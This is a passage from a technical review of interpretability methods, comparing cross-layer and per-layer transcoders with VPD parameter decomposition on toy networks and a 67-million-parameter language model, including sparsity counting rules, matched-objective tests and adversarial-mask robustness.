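In the two-layer network, a PLT would have separate latents for each layer, and someone would have to match the two that serve the same input. A CLT could use one latent per input with two decoder vectors, one for each layer's share of the computation. This is very close to the expected answer, and CLTs were designed for this kind of case. The CLT would be misleading only to the extent that the second MLP uses the first one's output, which the network's architecture allows.

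A transcoder can match a network's outputs without matching its mechanism, even with one layer. A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, illustrates this with a network that computes absolute values using two neurons per input, $\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Repeated training examples can cause this mismatch. If the same combination of inputs occurs very often, a latent reserved for that combination can write the whole answer, which is sparser than using one latent per active input.

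### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

The Boolean network in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows what can go wrong when the second layer really does depend on the first. The researchers set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. Four neurons in the first MLP compute

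$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if a and b differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1 if c and d differ. A single neuron in the second MLP then computes $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them responded to the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values. The CLT had replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. A PLT trained on the same network found the second step correctly,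 with a second-layer encoder that read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

The usual sparsity penalties favour the shortcut. With a TopK rule, an active latent can have any number of decoder vectors without an added penalty. Other CLTs are penalised on the length of all the latent's decoder vectors joined into one, so two decoder vectors of length 1 add 1.41 to the penalty if they belong to the same latent, but 2 if they belong to separate latents. The researchers suggest penalising each decoder vector separately, which would remove this difference, but they had not tested it systematically.

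A commenter objected that the CLT's circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. For example, with a = 2, b = −2 and c = d = 2, the real network outputs 2 although only one XOR is true, and a lookup table might not make the same mistake. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, just as there are several ways to multiply two numbers. But the CLT already makes one wrong prediction, because its circuit implies that the second layer does nothing with the intermediate values, and the real network can't produce the answer without its second-layer neuron.

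A lookup table is easy in an example this small, and the researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be impossible in networks with many more inputs. They did find a sign of the same tendency in GPT-2 small. Their CLT often used more than three times as many latents in the first layer as in later ones, while comparable PLTs used similar numbers across layers.

Parameter decomposition can't take this shortcut, because its pieces have to add up to the original matrix in each layer. It might still give an incomplete answer. If only the final output counts, both XORs matter on the same four inputs, those for which that output is true. The first layer's input matrix has rank two, so SPD would need two subcomponents, but its loss would not clearly favour one subcomponent per XOR over two mixtures of them.

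### The dispute over compressed computation

In the June 2025 forum post *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues argue that the compressed computation network beats the baseline by exploiting noise, and that it has no clever way to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, supervised the work.

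The noise comes from the random embedding. The columns of $E$ are only nearly perpendicular, so $E^{\top}E$ is not quite the identity matrix, and the residual stream mixes a little of every active input into every output. To get the right total, the MLP has to produce

$$\text{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-E^{\top}E.$$

The labels in the original task are exact, but the MLP is effectively trained on labels with an extra term $Mx$. The entries of $M$ are zero on the diagonal and typically about 0.03 off it. They are the same for every example, so the MLP can learn them.

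A rough explanation for why the additional task reduces the error is that $\text{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x/2+|x|/2$, so the linear part of what the MLP must produce is $x/2+Mx$. Along some input directions, $M$ is negative and cancels much of $x/2$, which leaves little to compute. The MLP can then use its 50 neurons mainly for the directions where $M$ is positive. For 100 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the eigenvalues of $M$ range from about −0.7 to 0.5, so the cancellation is substantial even though each entry of $M$ is small.

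The experiments support this explanation. On the scale that Bhagat and colleagues use, the baseline solution, with one neuron for each of 50 inputs, has an error of 0.083 per input, and the trained network reaches about 0.06. They replaced the embedding with an explicit matrix $M$ and trained networks with different amounts of mixing. With no mixing, the networks did not beat the baseline. As mixing increased, the error fell almost linearly at first, then rose again when the mixing became very strong. The neurons' reading and writing directions lay mostly in the space where $M$ has positive eigenvalues. Untrained weights built from a factorisation of $M$ also beat the baseline, though by less than the trained network did.

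Braun and colleagues thought the residual stream might help training without being the source of the advantage. To check this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then continued training it without the mixing. The error immediately rose to the baseline or above. This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, although Bhagat and colleagues say they have not fully worked out how the trained network operates.

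The challenge makes the 100 pieces of $W_{\text{in}}$ less impressive, though not wrong. The 100 input directions are linearly independent, so any input matrix can be split into one rank-one piece per input, and removing a piece has no effect when its input is zero. SPD should therefore favor 100 pieces for almost any network in which all 100 inputs affect the neurons, whether or not the network computes 100 separate functions. Finding the right directions in a 1,000-dimensional space is still a success, but it is mainly evidence that SPD can recover sparse inputs, which results on the toy model of superposition had already shown.

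The neuron contributions are also an incomplete check, because they measure only how input $i$ affects output $i$, while the correction for mixing consists of effects on the other outputs. Two decompositions could agree on every contribution and still handle $Mx$ differently. Bhagat and colleagues examined the one-layer network, but the deeper ones have the same kind of embedding and residual stream, so the objection probably applies to them too.

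The SPD paper refers readers to the challenge for a discussion of how the network may perform its task. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues still write that parameter decomposition can identify known mechanisms in toy models, including ones that work on representations in superposition. The toy model of superposition supports that statement even without compressed computation.

A more direct response was to fix the test. Theory presented no obvious obstacle. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, by Adler and Shavit, derives a minimum number of neurons for tasks such as pairwise logical operations, and this minimum grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of features. Lucius Bushnaq suggested changing the loss function, and *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes the result. The new network has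 no residual connection, so $M$ is zero, and it trains on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Ignoring half of the inputs now greatly increases the loss, because the fourth power gives large errors more weight. The trained network handles all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and the output matrix reads each result from roughly the same set.

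This network is a better example of computation with shared neurons, but its known solution doesn't settle how many components $W_{\text{out}}$ should have. Each output combines the neurons in its own way, which suggests 100 components. However, the sets of neurons overlap, so an active input also slightly affects other outputs, and removing the components for those outputs would slightly change the result. Whether 100 components or one large component is the better answer depends on how much of this interference a decomposition has to reproduce.

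## Reconstruction against sparsity on a 67-million-parameter language model

The correct decomposition of a language model is unknown, so researchers usually test a method indirectly. They run the model with only the few units that the method marks as active on each token, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition. In the Boolean network, for example, a CLT reproduced all of the outputs with the wrong circuit. Still, if two methods reconstruct equally well, the one that needs fewer units gives a shorter description, as long as the units are about the same size. The units in this comparison differ in size, so how they are counted matters almost as much as the results.

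### The model and the test

The target model has a residual stream of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons in each of its four MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences with 512 tokens each, or about 52 billion tokens. Its cross-entropy loss on held-out text is 2.71, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7%. The eight MLP matrices hold 18.9 million weights, two thirds of the weights outside the embedding table.

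The researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and recorded the CE degradation, the rise in loss compared with the intact model. A CE degradation of 0.3 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a quarter, from 6.7% to 4.9%.

A transcoder replaces the whole MLP. VPD replaces each of the MLP's two matrices, on each token, with the full-strength sum of the subcomponents that the importance network scores above a chosen threshold. With all 24 of the model's matrices replaced this way, including those in attention, the loss is 2.94 at a threshold of 0, 2.95 at 0.1 and 3.02 at 0.5. Subcomponents with an importance between 0 and 0.1 therefore contribute almost nothing, although they count as active at the lowest threshold.

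Lowering the loss from 2.94 to 2.71 took most of the target model's training. The model had already reached 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, or about 6 billion tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with the 10% that other researchers reported for GPT-4 when an SAE with 16 million latents replaced the activations of a single layer. They add that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently, which may not be true.

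Bushnaq and colleagues trained the baseline PLTs and CLTs with dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents and an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active latents per token.

### Three ways to count active units

Suppose a PLT and a CLT each have 16 active latents per layer, and a VPD decomposition has 16 active subcomponents per matrix. All three then have an L0 of 16, but they are equally sparse only under the first of the three counting rules that Bushnaq and colleagues use.

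That rule counts the average number of active units per module, where a module is one layer of a transcoder or one weight matrix.

Another rule counts the units that help reconstruct one MLP output. The PLT still has 16. VPD has 32, because an MLP has two matrices. CLT latents also write to later layers, so 16 latents contribute to the first MLP's output, 32 to the second, 48 to the third and 64 to the fourth. On a straightforward reading of the rule, the CLT's average is 40.

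The last rule adds up the parameters of all active units. An MLP subcomponent has 3,840 and a PLT latent 1,536. A CLT latent has 3,840 in the first layer and 768 fewer in each later one, because it writes to one layer fewer. The totals for the four MLPs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PLT:}&\quad 4\times16\times1{,}536=98{,}304\\
\text{CLT:}&\quad 16\times(3{,}840+3{,}072+2{,}304+1{,}536)=172{,}032\\
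\text{VPD:}&\quad 8\times16\times3{,}840=491{,}520
\end{aligned}$$

| What is counted, at an L0 of 16 | PLT | CLT | VPD | Order, sparsest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per module | 16 | 16 | 16 | All equal |
| Active units per MLP output | 16 | 40 | 32 | PLT, VPD, CLT |
| Total active parameters | 98,304 | 172,032 | 491,520 | PLT, CLT, VPD |

To be as sparse as a PLT with $k$ active latents per layer, VPD can use $k$ subcomponents per matrix when counting per module, $k/2$ when counting by MLP output, and $k/5$ when counting parameters. Against a CLT, the limits are $k$, $1.25k$ and $0.35k$, so counting by MLP output allows VPD more subcomponents than counting per module.

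None of these rules is clearly right. Counting per module treats half an MLP as equivalent to a whole one, which favors VPD. The parameter count corrects for this, but it includes all 3,840 numbers in a subcomponent even if most of them are close to zero. It also leaves out the 3,072 neurons between VPD's two matrices, which anyone following the computation still has to account for. All three rules omit the size of the dictionary. Picking out one latent takes about 15 bits in a dictionary of 32,000 and 12 bits in one of 4,000, so some of the larger transcoders' flexibility goes uncounted.

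VPD has an average L0 of 205, meaning that 205 subcomponents have an importance above zero on an average token, or about 8.5 for each of the 24 matrices. If the MLP matrices are close to this average, VPD has about 17 active units per MLP output and about 262,000 active parameters in the MLPs. A PLT would reach that many parameters with 43 active latents per layer, and a CLT with 24. These figures are only estimates because the published totals cover whole layers, including attention.

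### Results with each method's usual objective

In the main comparison, the transcoders were trained layer by layer, while VPD was trained on the output of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD had less CE degradation than either type of transcoder at the same sparsity under all three rules they used.

They describe this as Pareto domination, which normally means that one option is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one. By that definition, the claim is probably too strong. A PLT with 8 active latents per layer has only 49,152 active parameters, and VPD could match this only if fewer than 13 of its roughly 205 active subcomponents were in the MLPs. A stricter importance threshold would lower VPD's count, but probably not by that much. The claim makes more sense if it means that the VPD results lie below the line connecting transcoders of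 different sparsity. That is still a good result, especially when counting parameters, since each unit of L0 uses five times as many parameters in VPD as in a PLT.

However, the test measures what VPD was trained for. An MLP's output varies in many ways that hardly affect the next-token prediction. A transcoder with the usual loss has to use latents to reproduce all of this variation in proportion to its size, while VPD doesn't have to reproduce variation that doesn't matter to the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably makes the comparison somewhat unfair to transcoders.

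VPD is also at a disadvantage in this test. Its training masks attention matrices as well as MLP matrices, so its subcomponents have to work when both are incomplete. The transcoders only had to learn the MLPs, and the test leaves attention intact.

Bushnaq and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.41 for VPD's reconstruction of the model's hidden activations under random masks, and 0.33 for a variant with an added loss on those activations. VPD therefore loses fairly little by not training on them directly. They report no matching figure for transcoders, so these results don't show how much VPD gives up relative to transcoders on this measure.

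### Results with matched objectives

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders end to end to separate the effect of the method from that of the objective. These transcoders minimised the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and its predictions with the MLPs replaced, the same error measure that VPD uses.

End-to-end training raises a question that doesn't come up when each layer trains separately. Once the first MLP has an imperfect replacement, everything after it receives slightly wrong inputs. Should the second transcoder read these, or the inputs it would have received in the original model? The researchers tried three protocols:

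- In the error-propagating protocol, each encoder reads the altered residual stream, including the errors of earlier replacements.
- In the clean-input protocol, each encoder reads the residual stream of the original model, although all four MLPs have replacements.
- In the single-layer protocol, only one MLP at a time has a replacement, and the results are averages over the four layers.

They trained PLTs under all three protocols and CLTs under the first two, then tested every trained transcoder under all three. The description of this experiment gives 8, 16 and 32 active latents per token, while the list of training runs also includes 64. The main figures for CE degradation are as follows:

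| Method and training protocol | Tested with errors propagating | Tested with clean inputs | Tested one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLT, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 | No figure in the text |
| PLT, clean-input | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.23 with 16 active latents, 0.18 with 32 | No figure in the text |
| PLT, single-layer | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
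| VPD, importance above 0 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

For single-layer PLTs, the range of 0.56 to 0.99 is for replacing all four MLPs and does not separate the two kinds of input. CLTs followed the same pattern as PLTs. Across both types, switching to a protocol the transcoder had not trained on made CE degradation 3 to 20 times as large.

VPD no longer has a general lead when each PLT is tested under the conditions it was trained for. Those PLTs did better than VPD with clean inputs and with one layer replaced, and the best of them did at least as well as VPD when errors propagated. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the best transcoders beat VPD under matched conditions.

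How clearly VPD loses this matched comparison depends on how sparsity is counted, and Bushnaq and colleagues plot it only against active units per module. A clean-input PLT with 16 active latents had a CE degradation of 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. VPD has about 8.5 active subcomponents per matrix, so under the per-module rule it is sparser but has higher CE degradation. Counted by MLP output, the two are about equally sparse, with 16 active units for the PLT and 17 for VPD. Counted by parameters, the PLT uses about 98,000 and VPD about 262,000, so the PLT is better on both sparsity and CE degradation. The main comparison held up under all three rules, but the matched one would look worse for VPD under the two rules that were not plotted.

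### What stability across protocols means

Bushnaq and colleagues instead emphasize that VPD's CE degradation hardly changes between protocols, whereas an end-to-end transcoder can become almost useless under the wrong one. A CE degradation of 2.9 reduces the typical probability of the correct token to about a twentieth of its original value. They argue that if a transcoder had learned what each MLP computes, it would not matter much whether its inputs were clean. They conclude that a PLT trained with errors propagating learns to compensate for the mistakes of the PLTs before it, rather than just imitating its own MLP.

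This conclusion seems right. Clean-input training probably allows similar compensation, because the fourth transcoder reads a residual stream that contains everything the original first three MLPs wrote and can supply whatever their replacements left out. When errors propagate, the stream no longer contains that information. Low CE degradation after end-to-end training is therefore poor evidence that a transcoder's individual layers are faithful.

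It is less clear that VPD's stability comes from faithfulness. VPD's training masks a random subset of the 24 matrices at each position, so the number of altered matrices varies and their inputs are only sometimes clean. Bushnaq and colleagues give this variety as one reason for the stability. But this means VPD was trained in conditions like those of all three tests, while each transcoder was trained in the conditions of only one. A fairer baseline, which the experiment doesn't include, would be a transcoder trained with a random selection of layers replaced on each batch. It might lose some accuracy under its best protocol and gain a lot under the others, much like VPD.

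The two methods also select their active units from different inputs. When errors propagate, a PLT selects its latents from inputs that are already wrong, so a bad reconstruction in one layer can cause a bad selection in the next. VPD's importance network uses the original model's activations. Unless the researchers recalculated the importances from the altered run, VPD's selection stayed correct under every protocol, and errors could affect only the values passing through the selected subcomponents.

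Bushnaq and colleagues' other reason is their main argument for parameter decomposition, that a masked model uses a subset of the original computation. This could well help, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of varied training and clean selection.

Some of VPD's figures are also hard to reconcile, because removing less of the model should do less damage. Reducing all 24 matrices to subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss by 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94. In the matched experiment, which left attention intact, the same threshold gave a CE degradation of 0.32 to 0.42, and replacing only one MLP still raised the loss by at least 0.32. The single-layer PLTs follow the expected pattern. Their CE degradation is 0.13 to 0.19 for one layer and 0.56 to 0.99 for four, slightly more than four times as much.

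Bushnaq and colleagues don't explain the difference where they report these results. They may have used different text for the two evaluations or handled the masks differently. If the true figure for the MLPs is 0.23 or less, VPD would roughly match the clean-input PLT with 16 active latents, and the matched comparison would be much closer than it appears. But an extra loss in every VPD evaluation could also make the method look more stable than it is, by hiding differences between protocols.

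VPD never trains directly on the condition in this test, in which all the unneeded subcomponents are completely absent. Its random masks almost always leave them partly switched on. Bushnaq and colleagues write that adding this condition to the training loss would, and in practice does, make near-perfect reconstruction trivial without capturing more of the model's computation. So VPD could probably win the matched comparison too if it were trained for the test. Low CE degradation at a low L0 is easy to obtain with either family, and it is weak evidence about mechanisms unless the units also pass tests that their training targeted less directly.

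### How strong the baselines were

The transcoders in the main comparison were not obviously weak. Bart Bussmann, who trained them and ran the reconstruction comparison, knows BatchTopK well. The dictionary sizes were also reasonable. Four PLTs have 25 million parameters in total with about 4,000 latents each, and roughly 200 million with about 32,000 each. VPD's MLP subcomponents fall between these, at 102 million.

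The training budgets were much less equal. VPD trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences with 512 tokens each, or 13.1 billion tokens. Each transcoder trained on 500 million, about 26 times fewer. The transcoders didn't necessarily need more. In a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 16 active per token, the average latent is active on about 240,000 training tokens, which should be enough to learn a common feature. It may not be enough for rare features or for end-to-end training, where the layers have to adapt to each other. All transcoder runs also used the same learning rate, regardless of size or objective. Results at several training lengths would show whether the transcoders had stopped improving.

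VPD may also have had an advantage because it can vary the number of active units between layers. It has one sparsity penalty for the whole model, so it can use more subcomponents where they help the output most. Its L0, including attention, is 44.6 in the first layer, 18.9 in the second, 49.5 in the third and 92.0 in the fourth. BatchTopK lets a transcoder use more latents on difficult tokens, but each transcoder run has only one listed value of $k$, which suggests the same average for every layer.

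Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, measured how much this freedom helps a CLT. They used the 36-layer language model Qwen3-8B-Base and CLTs with 32,768 latents per layer. For each token, one version used exactly 10 latents in every layer. The other, which they proposed, ranked the latents of all layers together and kept the 360 with the largest effect on the output, so the total was the same but the number per layer could vary. They scored both on the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error in the MLP outputs divided by the variance of those outputs, averaged over layers.

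Free allocation reduced this error from 27.64% to 27.07%. The freely allocated CLT used 12 to 14 latents in most layers from the 10th to the 22nd and fewer than one in the last layer. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. In the five hardest layers, the gain was 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. These improvements are real but small, even though the researchers had an interest in finding large ones.

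If the effect is similar in the 67-million-parameter model, allocation explains little of VPD's lead over standard transcoders. But there are two reasons to expect a larger effect. First, a fixed budget restricts a CLT less than a PLT, because latents in early layers can help reconstruct the later ones. This is also why the CLT of Zhuo and colleagues could use almost no latents in the last layer, where VPD uses the most subcomponents. Second, their CLT distributed latents to reduce errors in the activations, with every layer weighted about equally, while VPD distributes subcomponents according to their effect on the final prediction. That difference could matter more when CE degradation is the score. Training PLTs with one budget for all four layers and an end-to-end loss would test this directly, and should not be difficult on a model this small.

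Zhuo and colleagues also tried a BatchTopK version that shared its budget of active latents across both layers and tokens. During training, when it could rank activations within a batch, its unexplained variance was 26.98%, the lowest of all. At inference, a fixed threshold for each latent replaced the ranking, and unexplained variance rose to 29.04%. The thresholds were too high because the researchers estimated each one only from batches in which its latent had been active. As a result, the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289.

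The transcoders in the VPD comparison may have lost some accuracy in the same way if they ran with thresholds, but this would have had a limited effect on the plot. A transcoder with fewer active latents moves towards the sparse end as its error rises, so it may stay close to the same curve. Using BatchTopK probably made the baselines stronger. The main alternative, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each latent and controls sparsity through a penalty. In the experiments of Zhuo and colleagues, a JumpReLU CLT left 32.17% of the variance unexplained with 452 active latents, and 41.2% of its latents had stopped firing. The choice of sparsity rule made a much larger difference than free allocation.

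The comparison lacks a simpler baseline that keeps only the most active neurons of the original MLP. This might do nearly as well, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many active transcoder latents in later layers closely match single neurons. A neuron has one row of 768 weights in the first matrix and one column of 768 in the second, so it has as many parameters as a PLT latent and would have the same count under all three rules. Like a subcomponent, it consists of the model's own weights. The baseline needs no dictionary training, and it would show how much of the performance of PLTs, CLTs and VPD comes from finding better units than the model's own neurons.

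## Whether unused parts can be removed without changing the output

CE degradation measures how closely the units a method marks as needed can reproduce the original output by themselves. It doesn't show whether the model uses the other units. Researchers can test that by removing units marked as unneeded and checking whether the output changes, but the result depends on which removals they try.

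### Two demands

The output should stay the same when researchers remove all the unneeded units together. A stricter requirement is that it also stays the same when they remove any combination of those units, wholly or partly.

Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to the score that the model gives to "cat" as the next token, and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged. If the probability of "cat" starts at 5%, removing only B multiplies the odds by about 20 and raises the probability to 51%, while removing only A lowers it to 0.3%. Both subcomponents can therefore have an importance of 0 under the weaker demand, but both need an importance close to 1 under the stronger one, because each matters as long as the other is present.

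VPD trains for the stronger requirement, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge may be too strict in some cases. If subcomponents A and B belong to the same parameter component, only removing them together should matter. But VPD groups subcomponents into components after training, so during training it also tests removals that would split a component. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

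### A decomposition that passes the weaker test and explains nothing

To show why the weaker demand isn't enough, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that is useless by design. For every training example $x$, someone makes up a low-rank component $\theta_x$ that gives the same output on $x$ as the full weights $\theta$:

$$f(x\,|\,\theta_x)=f(x\,|\,\theta).$$

In this construction, each training example $x$ has its own component, with importance 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other example. One last component, with importance 0 everywhere, equals the original weights minus the sum of all the others. The components add up to the original weights, and each example needs only its own component to reproduce the output perfectly. But building them requires no knowledge of the model's internals. They are effectively a lookup table of the training data and would not help on new examples.

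The lookup table passes the weaker test. It also gives the right output with every component switched on, because the components sum to the original model. It fails when only some of the unused components are on. For example, if only $\theta_{x_1}$ and $\theta_{x_2}$ are on when the model processes $x_1$, the weights are $\theta_{x_1}+\theta_{x_2}$, and there is no reason for this sum to give the right output.

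VPD has far too few subcomponents to memorise its training data like this, but it could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose a mechanism copies a two-dimensional input, which takes two subcomponents. A decomposition could replace them with 20 subcomponents with directions evenly spaced in the plane, each copying the part of the input along its own direction. An input along one of these directions would then need only one active subcomponent. But if the other 19 were on at half strength, the output would be 5.5 times too large. With unequal random masks, it would usually point in the wrong direction as well. The stronger demand therefore penalises this solution, although the weaker one rewards it.

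The stronger demand also allows researchers to combine explanations. If the set $S_1$ explains the output on one token and $S_2$ explains it on another, their union should work for both tokens. For the first token, the additional members of $S_2$ are just unneeded subcomponents that happen to be on. If a decomposition met only the weaker demand, its explanations could each work alone but fail when combined. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build an account of the whole model by combining explanations of single tokens.

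### VPD with its unneeded subcomponents reduced or removed

The VPD paper reports the model's cross-entropy loss under several kinds of masks, each applied to the 24 decomposed matrices without the remainders $\Delta^l$. It also converts each loss into "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its original training run that the target model took to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
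|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1, at full strength | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights, and that the remainders hold almost nothing the model needs. The lookup table would do equally well here, and would also do well when only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 remain, so neither result can rule out a decomposition of that kind. The loss rises by only 0.13 with random masks, which is better evidence because these masks leave a different mixture of unneeded subcomponents partly on at every token.

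Removing the unneeded subcomponents completely raises the loss more than leaving them on at about half strength. On an average token, about 9,800 subcomponents that are regularly used elsewhere have an importance of 0. Each may contribute very little, but removing all of them raises the loss by 0.23, so VPD meets even the weaker requirement only approximately.

The highest loss, 3.02, is less informative about the importance values because a threshold of 0.5 entirely removes a subcomponent with an importance of 0.4, which is supposed to keep at least 40% of its strength. The loss of 2.99 better measures how much damage the permitted removals can do when researchers make all of them at once, since every subcomponent then has the lowest strength its importance allows.

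### The comparison with a GPT-4 SAE

Bushnaq and colleagues compare the 10% for the GPT-4 SAE with a range of 8% to 27% for VPD. The 27% should not be part of this comparison because it comes from random masks. These leave the unneeded subcomponents at half strength on average, whereas an SAE's inactive latents contribute nothing. The comparable range for VPD is 8% to 12%, about the same as the SAE's result.

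VPD reaches this range while decomposing the whole model instead of one layer, which counts in its favour. But the models differ greatly in size, and the measure depends heavily on the shape of each model's training curve. The small model's loss hardly falls towards the end of training, so an increase of 0.01 is equivalent to a 17.6% cut in its training compute. It trained on about 780 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 or so that researchers often consider compute-efficient, and longer training flattens the end of the curve. OpenAI has not published the GPT-4 training curve needed to correct for this.

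A comparison on the same model would avoid this problem. The clean-input PLT with 16 active latents had a CE degradation of 0.23, which corresponds to recovering about 12% of pretraining compute on the small model's curve, but attention was left intact. On a single model, pretraining compute recovered is only another way to express the loss, so both measures rank the methods in the same order.

### Masks chosen to do damage

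Random masks are a weak test of the stronger requirement because their effects largely cancel. Suppose the model has 100 pairs like A and B, with contributions of +0.3 and −0.3, and a decomposition wrongly assigns all of them an importance of 0. Random masks would typically change the total by about 1.2. The worst masks, which keep every positive contribution and remove every negative one, would change it by 30.

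Bushnaq and colleagues searched for such masks by gradient ascent, as in VPD's training but with more steps. On 128 sequences of 512 tokens, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

At a divergence of 0.83, the typical probability of the tokens the original model predicts falls to 44% of its original value. Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised that text generated under such masks is not complete nonsense. At 3.84, the typical probability falls to about 2% of the original. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8, measured in the usual direction. The masks found after 160 steps therefore make the model confidently wrong, even though they change only subcomponents that the importance network rates as at least partly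 removable.

VPD does not meet the stronger demand, taken literally. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and that a better one is probably possible, but they also argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal.

### How much robustness is enough

With superposition, a network may contain many more circuits than it uses on any one input, and each inactive circuit still adds a little noise to the output. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The total is typically about 0.3, which the network can tolerate, but an adversary that removes only the negative contributions raises it to about 5. This could change the output, although the network doesn't use any of these circuits in the ordinary sense. To guarantee the same output whichever inactive circuits are removed, the decomposition would have to count all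 1,000 as important.

This is a good argument against letting the adversary choose new masks for every token. The noise differs from input to input, so masks that are harmful on one token should have little effect on the next. In the example, keeping the same 500 circuits on another input would give a typical total of only 0.2. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for masks that are harmful on many inputs at once, which would indicate a systematic fault in the decomposition.

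But the test that produced the 40.2 already works this way. The adversary had to use the same mask setting for each subcomponent across all 128 sequences, so it could not adapt the masks to each text. Noise specific to single inputs therefore probably doesn't explain most of the damage. The adversary could still have adapted to this batch, since it had thousands of settings to adjust. Applying the same masks to new text would show how much of the damage is systematic, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

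Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals that people would actually make, though they don't claim to know how much robustness is enough. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove subcomponents that matter only in biology texts, and the model should then behave as before on everything else. People are much less likely to choose a mask that an optimiser finds only after 320 steps.

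This standard is reasonable, but the published figures don't measure it, because random masks are not realistic edits and adversarial masks are designed to be unusual. A more relevant test would keep the subcomponents needed on one token, also switch on those needed on other tokens, and measure the change in output. This would directly check whether explanations can be combined. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest that their adversary could focus on the sets of subcomponents that are important elsewhere in the same batch.

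### Training with and without an adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a decomposition with the same settings but without the adversarial loss. The version with the adversarial loss had a much lower cross-entropy when the numbers $r$ in the masks were small, so that the unneeded subcomponents were almost completely off.

Training with random $r$ rarely prepares a decomposition for this condition. With 10,000 subcomponents in use, the average of $r$ is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51, so the decomposition can rely on the unneeded subcomponents being on at about half strength overall. An adversary can expose this reliance by switching off many of them together. The adversarial loss therefore seems to help with the weaker demand as well as the stronger one.

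Bushnaq and colleagues report that without an adversary in training, adversarial masks could make the reconstruction worse than random. VPD's adversarial loss makes such masks harder to find, but they can still be found with enough optimisation steps.

One reason may be that the training adversary is fairly weak. It keeps its masks from one batch to the next and updates them only three times per batch, which saves computation. But because the text changes with each batch, the adversary can't adapt to a particular text. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD could in principle trap this adversary in a poor solution, so they evaluate the decomposition with a new adversary that takes more steps.

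### Six subcomponents or 150

The choice between the two requirements can change the explanation of a single prediction. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. They kept the subcomponents fixed and varied only their importances.

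| How the researchers chose the set | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the others reduced as far as allowed | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker demand | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Of the six subcomponents that predict "her", four carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because the search removed subcomponents that support other predictions. Adversarial masks can switch those subcomponents back on and push the probability of "her" almost to zero. A search with random masks alone found 14 subcomponents, which did no better against adversarial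 masks.

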